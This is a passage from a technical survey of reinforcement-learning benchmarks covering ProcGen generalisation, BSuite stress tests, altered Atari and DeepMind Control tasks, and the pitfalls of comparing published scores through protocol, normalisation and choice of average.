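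The gap is also hard to interpret when comparing methods without the scores on both training and unseen levels. Cetin and colleagues also trained PPO on randomly cropped screens, a common way to discourage memorising. The average gap fell from 0.21 to 0.09 because the agent got worse at its training levels, while its score on unseen levels stayed at about 0.35. The best version of their own method, which uses curved geometry, had a larger gap of 0.16 but scored higher on unseen levels, at 0.47.

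Cobbe and colleagues also tested the effect of network size, comparing the small network from the early DQN work with three versions of the network design introduced with IMPALA. These had one, two and four times the usual number of channels, and so roughly 1, 4 and 16 times as many weights. Larger networks did better on unseen levels after training on 500 levels, and learned faster when training levels were unlimited. The small DQN network almost completely failed to learn.

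### Why an Atari score says nothing about new levels

Atari agents are ordinarily scored on the same game they trained on, with the same levels in the same order. There is no second set of levels to test them on, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap.

Cobbe and colleagues imitated this arrangement in ProcGen by starting every episode at the beginning of a fixed sequence of levels. Finishing a level led to the next one, and failing ended the episode. Agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became competent at the first several. The researchers then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

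This shows that an agent can get a respectable score in Atari-like training while learning very little about the game in general. It doesn't prove that every Atari agent has memorised its games. To look for memorisation in Atari itself, some researchers have tested agents on altered versions of the games.

### New maps in DMLab

DeepMind Lab can generate new map layouts while an agent trains (DeepMind, 2016). The eight exploration tasks in DMLab use this feature. According to *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021), each episode has a new maze and a random starting position, and the goals or objects also vary. The agent therefore has to learn and remember the layout within each episode, since a map memorised from an earlier one is no help.

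The usual DMLab score resembles a ProcGen score with unlimited training levels. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, the score for each task is an average over episodes that the agent played during training. A high score on the exploration tasks shows that the agent can handle mazes it hasn't seen, but there is no score from a limited training set to compare it with. On a task with a fixed map, such as one of the foraging tasks, a high score doesn't show that the agent can handle a new map.

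Two of the 30 tasks have separate training and test versions. In one, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, and the test version combines objects and rooms in ways that didn't occur in training. In the other, the agent has to pick up a special object to reach more rewards later. The software can also lock levels that researchers should use for evaluation but not for training. According to DeepMind's *Releases* page, the developers added a setting in February 2019 that allows access to these levels. The documentation lists it as off by default, which helps prevent researchers from training on them by accident.

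Ordinary tasks can also be made into a generalisation test. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* trains on the simpler version of each exploration task and tests on the harder version. This split is more demanding than ProcGen's because the test mazes are different in kind, for example larger.

### The 2020 competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results of a NeurIPS 2020 competition that scored sample efficiency and generalisation separately. Entrants submitted code and the organisers ran the training, so nobody could enter a pre-trained agent. The organisers also built four new games that entrants never saw, which made it harder to tune an agent to particular games.

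The ten best teams reached the final, which used all 16 ProcGen games and the four hidden ones. Each agent had 8 million frames and two hours on one GPU per game. It could train on unlimited levels in the sample efficiency track and on 200 in the generalisation track, and was tested on 1,000 random levels in both. Each agent had three attempts per track, and only the best counted, which favours agents whose results vary a lot.

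| Team | Unlimited levels | Rank | 200 levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 | 1 | 0.608 | 1 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 7 | 0.529 | 2 |
| Alpha | 0.707 | 4 | 0.519 | 3 |
| ttom | 0.639 | 9 | 0.494 | 4 |
| Gamma | 0.723 | 3 | 0.490 | 5 |
| zero | 0.643 | 8 | 0.470 | 6 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | 0.692 | 5 | 0.452 | 7 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 2 | 0.445 | 8 |
| Paseul | 0.585 | 10 | 0.396 | 9 |
| three_thirds | 0.692 | 6 | 0.369 | 10 |
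| Organisers' PPO | 0.370 | 11 | 0.200 | 11 |

Everyone scored lower when training on only 200 levels, and the organisers' PPO lost almost half its score. Both columns come from random test levels, so the drops measure the effect of training on fewer levels with the same number of frames, not the generalisation gap.

One team won both tracks, but the rankings below it differ considerably. The ten teams form 45 pairs, and only 27 finished in the same order in both tracks. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 22 pairs on average. The rules allowed teams to enter different agents in the two tracks, which may explain some of the difference.

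MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200. It used carefully tuned but otherwise ordinary PPO, with a penalty on large network weights. Such penalties are a standard defence against memorising, so it makes sense that the agent's performance dropped less than most when levels were scarce. TRI used PPG, a relative of PPO, and randomly shifted the screen images during training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

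Recent work suggests that a network's design can matter more than its size. Trumpp and colleagues were removing weights from the IMPALA network when a bug shrank one layer to a tiny fraction of its size. The agent still played well, so they looked more closely at that part of the network.

The IMPALA network's image-processing layers produce grids of numbers, and the next layer takes every number as input. Trumpp and colleagues replaced each grid with its average, which cut a typical version from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. Their largest network had 35% fewer weights than the IMPALA network and a 17% higher interquartile mean on unseen levels.

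On the easy setting, the two designs performed similarly on the training levels but differed more on unseen ones, so most of the benefit was in generalisation. Averaging a grid discards much of the information about where things are on the screen, which probably stops the agent from tying its choices to exact positions. Consistent with this, the gains were largest in games such as BigFish, where the view isn't centred on the player. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also reports significant gains from another change to the network, on ProcGen tasks with 200 training levels.

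In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (September 2026), Keshari examined whether the gap measures what researchers think it does. Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight games and compared it with an agent that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. The clearest case is Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem. The scores below are after 25 million frames.

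| Heist | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |

The gap was 3.94, and the agent had no measurable skill on new levels, where random play did about as well. After 8 million frames, PPO had scored 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on unseen ones, so the longer run improved only the training score. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel. Cetin and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with 7.42 on Heist's training levels and 2.92 on unseen ones.

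Keshari also found that scores depend on how the agent picks its actions during the test. The tester can sample each action from the probabilities in PPO's policy or always take the most probable one. On unseen levels of Miner, after 8 million frames, the same trained agents scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 compared with 22.89 for sampling.

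The Miner result likely arose because an agent that always takes its most probable action can get stuck. If the action leads back to the same screen, an agent without memory will choose it again, and ProcGen has no randomness to break the loop. Gamma, a team in the 2020 competition, noticed its agent doing this. Drawing actions purely at random caused too many early deaths, so the team shifted the draws towards the more probable actions, which raised scores in every game.

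Keshari checked 12 published ProcGen codebases, 11 of which test on unseen levels. All 11 sample actions at random from the policy for agents such as PPO, but in nine of them the programmers never set this explicitly for the test.

Keshari's agents were fairly weak, averaging 0.19 on the normalised scale on unseen levels after 8 million frames, and most results come from six runs per game. Stronger agents may depend less on how the tester picks their actions. But measuring random play takes only minutes, and in Heist it changes the interpretation of the generalisation gap.

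## Stress tests: noise, reward scale and altered tasks

A stress test alters a task in one controlled way, such as adding noise to the rewards, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much the agent's performance changes. Unseen ProcGen levels, by contrast, can differ from the training levels in layout, enemies and background at once, so researchers can't tell from a low score alone which difference caused it.

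By this definition, letting episodes of Gym's Hopper continue after a fall is a stress test if nothing else changes. Comparing the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper is not, because the body, the reward and the rule for ending episodes all differ.

### BSuite's experiments and scores

BSuite consists mostly of stress tests. Each experiment varies one difficulty over a range, using small tasks to limit other difficulties. Osband and colleagues fix the environments, the number of episodes and the analysis, which converts the results into a score from 0 to 1.

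The usual score depends on regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, averaged over the run:

score = 1 − (agent's regret ÷ random play's regret)

Random play scores 0, and an agent that plays perfectly from the first episode scores 1. Mistakes made while learning lower the score, so if two agents end up equally good, the one that learned faster scores higher. The software also averages the scores in each of the seven categories and plots them as a profile of the agent. Each of the four experiments below tests a different difficulty.

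**Noise.** In the simplest task, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options that pay fixed rewards between 0 and 1. The noisy version adds a random number to each reward, from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. At the highest setting, an agent would need to try an option roughly (10 ÷ 0.1)² = 10,000 times to estimate its reward to within about 0.1, which would take the whole run. DQN's average score across the five noise levels is 0.71, compared with 0.93 without noise.

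Another test changes the reward scale in Catch, a game in which a block falls down a small grid and the agent moves left or right along the bottom row to catch it. The altered version multiplies the rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The best policy stays the same, but rewards can be 10,000 times larger in one run than in another, so a learning rate that suits rewards of around 1 may be far too low or too high. DQN's score drops only from 0.92 to 0.85, while the score of an actor-critic agent, which adjusts its policy directly as PPO does, drops from 0.87 to 0.17.

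In the memory test, the agent has to repeat a bit that it saw between 1 and 100 steps earlier. Osband and colleagues tested an actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The agent did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training method passed corrections back through only 30 steps. DQN, which has no such memory, failed at every length above 1.

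The tested lengths are closer together at the short end, so the score doesn't measure the number of steps directly. On a logarithmic scale, a length of 30 is about 74% of the way from 1 to 100, which is consistent with the score of 0.70 that Hafner and colleagues list for an agent of the same kind. That score therefore doesn't mean that the agent remembers the bit for 70 steps.

Deep Sea tests exploration by giving the agent a single reward of 1 if it moves right at every step, while the penalties for those moves total only 0.01. Each square has its own fixed rule for which of the two actions moves the agent right, so repeating one action doesn't work. An agent that learns from the small penalties before it finds the reward will tend to move left.

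On a grid with 20 rows, an agent moving at random would need about a million episodes to reach the reward, roughly 100 times as many as the run allows. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent learns faster than expected from random exploration.

Bootstrapped DQN solves the task by training several networks and using the differences between them to estimate its uncertainty. It failed on large grids with one or three networks but solved them reliably with 10 or 30. DreamerV3, which explores mainly through randomness in its policy, scores zero. Its learned model probably helps little here because the training data contains no examples of the reward.

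### DreamerV3's profile

Hafner and colleagues list these averages for each category:

| Category | DreamerV3 | Bootstrapped DQN | DQN | Recurrent actor-critic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic competence | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Credit assignment | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Exploration | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Generalisation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
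| Memory | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Noise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Reward scale | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Average of the categories | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

DreamerV3 has the best average on BSuite, but it almost completely fails at exploration, where Bootstrapped DQN scores 0.68. On memory, DreamerV3 scores 0.62 and Bootstrapped DQN scores 0.02. Without the memory category, Bootstrapped DQN would have the higher average, 0.66 to 0.63. For a problem with rare rewards, the exploration score is more useful than the average for choosing an agent.

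The category names can also be misleading. "Noise" covers eight tasks, but only five are noisy copies of the basic problems. On those five, DreamerV3, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN all average between 0.67 and 0.68. DreamerV3 beats DQN in the category because of two other tasks, in which only the first decision matters and the agent has to ignore a lot of irrelevant information. Bootstrapped DQN does no better than DQN on those two. Its category score is higher than DQN's because of the stochastic version of Deep Sea, where it scores 0.90 and DQN scores zero.

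Profiles are more informative when agents differ in only one part. Osband and colleagues trained DQN with three optimisers. Plain gradient descent did worse than the two adaptive optimisers, RMSProp and Adam, in every category, and was especially weak on generalisation and reward scale. Since only the optimiser and its retuned learning rate differed, the optimiser is the likely cause.

### A high score or a small drop

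The word "robust" can refer to two different results. The level is the agent's score on the altered task. The drop is how much it lost because of the change:

drop = score on the original task − score on the altered task

BSuite's category scores are levels. Readers can work out the drops from the scores on individual tasks, because the five basic problems also come in rescaled and noisy versions. These are the averages over the five problems, with drops calculated before rounding:

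| Agent | Original | Rescaled rewards | Drop | Noisy rewards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Recurrent actor-critic | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

DreamerV3 has the highest score with rescaled rewards, but rescaling affects PPO least. Measuring this effect also requires the scores on the original tasks. PPO and Bootstrapped DQN both score 0.60 on the rescaled tasks, but PPO scored the same on the originals, while Bootstrapped DQN lost almost a third of its score.

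A small drop can also be misleading, because an agent that does no better than random play can't score much lower. PPO and random play both score 0.10 on all three versions of mountain car, the problem of driving a weak car up a hill. But even without mountain car, PPO's average falls only from 0.725 to 0.720. A more likely reason for the small drop is that PPO usually rescales the signal it learns from, so multiplying every reward by 100 makes little difference.

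When rewards are noisy, PPO's average score falls by 0.20 on four of the five problems, about as much as DQN's. On the fifth, choosing the best option, its score rises from 0.38 to 0.61, perhaps because the noise keeps it from settling on a poor option too early. Including this rise reduces PPO's average loss to 0.11.

The scale test also understates how much rescaling lowers scores. One of the five multipliers is 1, so a fifth of the "rescaled" runs use the original rewards. If those runs score the same as the original task, the drop in the other runs is a quarter larger than the table shows, or about 0.21 for DQN and 0.07 for DreamerV3.

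DreamerV3 is the better choice for training an agent on badly scaled rewards, because the level matters most there and 0.82 is better than 0.60. The drop is more useful for judging whether an algorithm depends on the scale of its rewards.

### Altering the task before or after training

BSuite trains a new copy of the agent on each altered task, so it tests the learning algorithm. If the rewards are 100 times larger, for example, the agent receives them that way from the first episode. The experiment with sticky actions also tested the learning algorithm, since its agents trained with the delays.

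A researcher can instead train an agent on the original task, stop learning and then alter the task. This tests the trained policy, as the generalisation gap does with new levels. The two approaches may give opposite results. For example, an agent might fail when its character changes colour, even if the same algorithm could easily learn to play with the new colour from the start.

### Simpler Atari games that agents fail

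In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained policies on altered Atari games. They looked for changes that would make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person, because an agent that fails a harder version may fail due to the added difficulty.

The HackAtari software contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle normally follows the height of the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to judge where the ball is and play well without tracking the ball properly. HackAtari makes the paddle stand still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This should make the game easier because the opponent is worse, but the paddle no longer reveals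 the ball's height.

The main test covered 17 games and about 30 variations. The agents included PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three agents derived from DQN. Each had trained on the original game for 200 million frames and then played 30 episodes of each version with no further training.

For comparison, about 130 people played online, at least eight per game. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a score, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. This part covered 15 games. The table shows five of them, with the score on the original game followed by the score on the variation:

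| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's character turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway, all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

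In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. With the traffic stopped, people doubled their score and DQN didn't get across at all.

Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to random play, because an alteration can also change what random play earns:

change = (altered margin − original margin) ÷ original margin

Here a margin is a score minus the score of random play on the same version. Random play scores −20.6 on both versions of Pong. DQN's margin falls 86%, from 39.6 to 5.6, while people's margin rises 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4.

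People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their score fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change alters the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its margin on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents mostly did worse.

The Kangaroo result probably has a different cause from the Boxing result. The Boxing test changes only a colour, so the agents must have relied on that colour. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a young kangaroo at the top of the screen. Blüml and colleagues note that agents favour fighting over the rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes the agents' main source of points. The agents may recognise everything on the screen and still have no useful policy for reaching the top.

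Showing agents where the objects are, instead of the raw screen, helped with a change of colour but not with a change in how to earn points. Two versions of PPO that see only masks marking the objects scored 80 and 96 in Boxing with the red character, compared with −1 for ordinary PPO. Both mask-based versions scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The agents' failures are large and hard to dismiss, but several features of the study exaggerate the difference between agents and people.

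People could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People also played the altered game last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may have come from experience with the game in general. The comparison might be fairer if the agents also got some training on the altered game, or if people were scored only on their first attempt.

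For the human study, Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. The results on these 15 games therefore show that such variations exist, but don't measure how an average variation affects an agent. Some variations in the larger set did no harm. For example, DQN's score in Star Gunner rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stopped moving. Every agent still had a lower interquartile mean over the larger set than on the original games, so the overall decline doesn't depend on the choice of 15.

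The formula for the change can also exaggerate gains. In the altered version of Asterix, random play scores 2,063 instead of 219, so points are evidently easier to earn or worth more. The human score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, a gain of about 1,500% under the formula. Much of that gain probably comes from the scoring rather than better play.

People's improvements are also a poor guide to how well they played. In Pong, they improved while the agents got worse, but IMPALA still scored far higher on the altered game, with 6 to their −12. Despite its drops in score, IMPALA's interquartile mean over all the variations remained above that of expert human players. Its larger network may be part of the reason, though the study didn't test this separately.

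The study also doesn't show that DQN or PPO can't learn the simpler games, because nobody retrained them on the altered versions. If PPO learned Kangaroo without enemies from scratch, that would suggest its failure came from what it learned on the original game, and training on several variations might fix it.

### Distracting backgrounds in DeepMind Control

DeepMind Control normally shows a body against a plain, fixed background. The Distracting Control Suite keeps the same tasks, physics and rewards but places moving natural images behind the body. A perfect agent would therefore score just as well, as long as it could still see the body.

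In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) used a version with a new random background image at every step. They left out the suite's changes to the camera angle and the body's colours, so only the background differed. They trained DreamerV3 and their own agent, TaskSense, five times on each of six tasks, with a budget of 500,000 frames. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, plain | TaskSense, distracting |
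|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 125 | 865 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 267 | 755 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 1 | 221 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 966 | 977 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 738 | 959 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 286 | 474 | 531 |
| Average | 777 | 397 | 708 | 490 |

DreamerV3 lost about half of its average score, but the loss varied enormously between tasks. It could still stand almost perfectly but could hardly hop. The same background could have seemed harmless or disastrous depending on which tasks were averaged.

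DreamerV3's losses probably come from how it learns its model, which has to reconstruct the whole image. A large background therefore counts for more than a thin pole, even though only the pole matters for the task. TaskSense covers parts of the image with a learned mask before the model receives it. To stop the mask from hiding everything, a second network has to infer the agent's latest action from the remaining image, which favours the parts that the agent controls.

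TaskSense did better than DreamerV3 on all six distracting tasks, though neither made real progress on Cartpole Swingup or Hopper Hop. Islam and Huber write that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on the plain tasks, but its average there is 9% lower, mainly because of Walker Run and Cheetah Run. TaskSense scored higher on Walker Run with the distracting background than without it, which suggests that something other than distraction limited its score on the plain version.

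The kind of distraction also affects which method works. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six DeepMind Control tasks with either videos playing in order or unrelated random frames as backgrounds. An agent that looks for predictable things may mistake a video for part of the task, because video is partly predictable. Random frames are unpredictable, but they change the whole picture at every step.

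The StarWM agent learns where to look by predicting its own actions and by finding what stays consistent from one moment to the next. With random frames, the standard version did better than the other agents. With ordinary video, it clearly beat agents that reconstruct the whole image, but it needed information about rewards to match or beat the best agents that don't reconstruct images. The results come from three runs per task.

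Zhang and colleagues divide each agent's score with distractions by DreamerV3's score on the plain task and call the result a recovery ratio. The ratio measures how well an agent performs with distractions, not how far its performance drops, because it ignores the agent's own score without them. From Islam and Huber's averages, TaskSense's recovery ratio is 490 ÷ 777 = 63%, but TaskSense kept 490 ÷ 708 = 69% of its own score on the plain tasks. DreamerV3's figure is 51% on both measures.

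The researchers also looked inside the agents, which BSuite deliberately avoids so that it can compare any two agents by their behaviour. In a separate test without rewards, they showed each agent a coloured shape in front of random video frames and checked whether they could read its colour, shape and size from the agent's internal state. When the agents had to predict 15 steps ahead without new images, DreamerV3 lost track of the shape, while StarWM kept all three properties nearly perfectly. This supports the idea that backgrounds harm DreamerV3 by taking up space in its model.

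Both studies trained the agents with the distracting backgrounds from the start, so they test how well the algorithms learn despite distraction. A DreamerV3 policy trained on plain backgrounds and then moved to a distracting one might score well below 397, because it would not have learned to ignore the distraction.

Physical changes to the same tasks would instead test whether an agent can handle different dynamics. A longer pole or a heavier leg looks almost the same on camera but responds differently to each action, so masking the background wouldn't help. The results for TaskSense and StarWM don't show how either agent would perform after such changes.

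## When two scores on the same suite can be compared

To show that a new agent beats an old one, researchers often copy the old agent's score from its paper. This comparison is valid only if both scores use the same protocol, rescaling and type of average, and come from enough training runs to rule out luck. Published comparisons can fail on any of these points even when the frame budget and tasks match.

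### Differences in protocol on Atari 100k

Hafner and colleagues compared the methods and protocols of six agents with published results on Atari 100k. Some differences, such as searching ahead before each move, are part of an agent's method, so a comparison ought to include them. The differences in the table below are more of a problem because they change the game, the scoring or the settings for one game. The last row gives each agent's mean human-normalised score.

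| | SimPLe | SPR | EfficientZero | IRIS | TWM | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher image resolution | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information about lost lives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Early resets | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Separate evaluation episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special setting for one game | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean score | 33% | 62% | 190% | 105% | 96% | 125% |

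Many Atari games give the player several lives. If the software ends a training episode whenever the player loses a life, the agent learns that no reward follows, which gives it a stronger reason to stay alive. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, trained DQN with and without this rule and found a large effect on its scores. The rule is off by default in the software libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Two researchers who accept the defaults may therefore train the same agent under different rules without noticing.

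Early resets restart a game before it ends, so the agent sees more varied situations within its budget. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* gives this as a reason why EfficientZero is difficult to compare with the other agents. The published scores don't show how much the resets contributed to EfficientZero's 190%.

Some researchers score an agent on separate evaluation episodes, which it plays after it stops training. DreamerV3's score comes from the games it plays while still learning and exploring, which probably lowers the score a little.

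IRIS has its own exploration setting for Freeway, where it scored 31 and DreamerV3 scored 0. If IRIS had also scored 0 there, its mean over the 26 games would have fallen from 105% to about 101%.

Most of these differences probably help the agents that have them, and DreamerV3 has none. Its protocol is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over IRIS and TWM, but it might explain why DreamerV3 scores lower than EfficientZero.

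Other rules can differ too, including whether the emulator uses sticky actions. In Phoenix, only 8 of the 18 joystick inputs have distinct effects, and most libraries offer the agent just those 8. *Deep Double Q-learning (2025)* keeps all 18 in every game, on the grounds that a shortened list gives the agent game-specific knowledge and should make the game easier. Castro found that the choice between the full and shortened lists can also greatly change DQN's scores.

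The rule for ending a scored game also matters. *AtariBench (2026)*, which uses Atari games to test models that handle both images and text, scores a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game at once if it ends early. When games instead ran until the model lost, scores depended partly on how cautiously it played, and they varied more between runs in both games tested.

### Reporting the best of several scores

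An agent's score goes up and down during training, so researchers have to choose which evaluations to report. Averaging the last few is fairly safe. Some papers report the highest score instead, which raises the result even if the agent is no better.

Suppose an agent's true score is 100, and chance shifts each evaluation with a standard deviation of 20. The average of ten evaluations will be close to 100, but the highest of the ten will be about 131 on average if the errors follow a bell curve.

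A well-known comparison on Atari 100k scored its two agents by different rules. CURL, a model-free agent, was reported to have a higher median score than DER, the version of Rainbow retuned for a small budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that CURL's score was the maximum of ten evaluations during training. Scored the same way, DER was far above CURL's published result. DER was also better when both agents were scored at the end of training. CURL's result came from 20 runs, more than almost any other at the time, but extra runs can't correct for a scoring rule that favours one agent.

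For another agent, SUNRISE, the reported score on each game was the best from eight hyperparameter settings. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER, but varied a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect. Picking the best of the eight results for each game still reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

A practical user could train an agent several times and keep the best copy, which is one argument for reporting a maximum score. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this is a different algorithm from training once. The maximum over N runs is a single result for that algorithm, so a proper test would repeat the whole procedure several times. Training N times also uses N times as much experience, which matters on a suite meant to measure sample efficiency.

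### What counts as 100%

Raw scores can't be averaged across games because a point is worth much more in some games than in others. The usual solution on Atari is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

For DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, two of the games work out as follows:

- Boxing: (82 − 0) ÷ (12 − 0) = 683%
- Krull: (8,171 − 1,598) ÷ (2,666 − 1,598) = 615%

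Over 26 games, these two add (683 + 615) ÷ 26 = 50 points to the mean of 125%.

Rescaling never changes which of two agents leads on a single game, since both scores go through the same formula, but it does change how much each game counts in the mean. The reference player beat random play by 12 points in Boxing and by 1,068 in Krull, so one extra point in Boxing raises the mean as much as 89 extra points in Krull.

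According to Castro, the "human" reference is the games tester employed for the 2015 DQN paper, so a score of 683% in Boxing depends partly on how well that tester played the game. The reference values also vary somewhat between papers, and Hafner and colleagues chose the most common ones.

Record normalisation replaces the tester's score with the human world record. DreamerV3's results in Boxing and Krull look almost equally good when normalised by the tester's score. With record normalisation, its 82 points in Boxing become 82%, because the record is 100, but its Krull score becomes only 6%, because the record is 104,100.

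On Atari 200M, DreamerV3's mean over the 57 games is 3,381% of the tester's level but 74% of the record. A few high scores raise even the second figure. DreamerV3 scored 745% of the record in Up N Down, which alone adds 13 points to the mean. Capping each game's score at 100% of the record lowers the mean to 38%. MuZero comes second on all three scales, with 3,054%, 66% and 34%.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid normalising scores by human records in their main results because agents usually play for at most 30 minutes per game, while people set some of the records over many hours. An agent could therefore play better than the record holder but run out of time before matching the record.

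On ProcGen, some papers express each score as a multiple of PPO's score, so the result depends on which version of PPO they use. Hafner and colleagues list two versions with the same frame budget, one scoring 2.25 on Heist and the other 6.87. DreamerV3's score of 8.51 is 378% of the first and 124% of the second. Agarwal and colleagues recommend ProcGen's own normalised scale instead, partly because a few games can dominate a mean of PPO multiples.

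### Mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap

On Atari 100k, IRIS has a higher mean score than TWM (105% to 96%) but a lower median (29% to 51%), so a paper could truthfully report either one as the better method.

IRIS scored much higher than TWM on a few games, such as Breakout (about 290% of human level, compared with 64% for TWM) and Assault (about 250%, compared with 89%). TWM did better on many of the games in the middle of the range, which determine the median.

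Agarwal and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the interquartile mean, which they calculate by pooling the scores from all runs of all games and averaging the middle half. With 26 games and five runs each, that is about 65 of the 130 scores, far more than the median uses.

The optimality gap measures how far an agent falls short of a target, usually human level:

optimality gap = average of (1 − score), counting scores above 1 as 1

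A lower gap is better. An agent that scores 683% in Boxing gets no more credit than one that scores 100%, so an agent can reduce the gap only by improving on games where it scores below human level.

The last two rows of this table use each agent's average score on each game, because Hafner and colleagues don't list the individual runs.

| Atari 100k | DreamerV3 | IRIS | TWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 125% | 105% | 96% |
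| Median | 49% | 29% | 51% |
| Interquartile mean | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Optimality gap | 47% | 48% | 48% |

The mean separates the three agents clearly, but the interquartile mean and the optimality gap hardly separate them. DreamerV3's 20-point lead over IRIS comes from its highest-scoring games. Pooling the individual runs gives slightly different values, since averaging each game's runs first can hide bad runs. The IRIS paper, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), reports an interquartile mean of 50% and an optimality gap of 51%.

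Other pairs of agents show similar effects. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens (2024)* introduces DART, which has about the same mean as IRIS but beat it on 18 of the 26 games, and its interquartile mean is 15% higher. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization (2024)*, a successor to IRIS leads STORM by 139% to 127% on the mean but only by 65% to 64% on the interquartile mean. The same paper lists DreamerV3's mean as 110% instead of 125%, probably because the results came from an earlier version of the agent. Copying a score therefore requires checking the agent's version as well as its name.

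The interquartile mean is a poor measure of progress on the hardest games, because an agent could drop to zero on all the games in its lowest quarter without changing it. The optimality gap includes those games, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it ranks some Atari 200M agents differently. Several newer agents had higher averages than older ones but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

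Two averages of the same kind can also cover different games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization (2026)* tests an agent on 56 Atari games, but the older agents in its comparison have published scores on only 49 of them. Switching from one set to the other changes the new agent's median by 21 percentage points. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of games and found that the choice of subset could change which agent ranked higher. He recommends paying less attention to averages and comparing agents game by game.

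### Scores with a fixed maximum

Averages behave differently on DeepMind Control, where every task has a maximum score of 1,000. No task can supply 40% of the total as Boxing and Krull do. These are the results for the 18 tasks with measurements as input, for DreamerV3 and two model-free agents:

| DeepMind Control | DreamerV3 | D4PG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 754 | 733 | 705 |
| Median | 871 | 792 | 801 |
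| Interquartile mean | 840 | 807 | 769 |

The means are below the medians here, whereas DreamerV3's mean on Atari 100k is far above its median. Agents do well on most of the Control tasks, but a few very low scores, such as those on Acrobot Swingup and Hopper Hop, pull the mean down. The optimality gap adds no information on this suite, because it equals 1 minus the mean when no score can exceed the target.

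When two scores are close, the choice of average can still change which agent ranks higher. D4PG scores higher than DMPO on the mean and interquartile mean but lower on the median.

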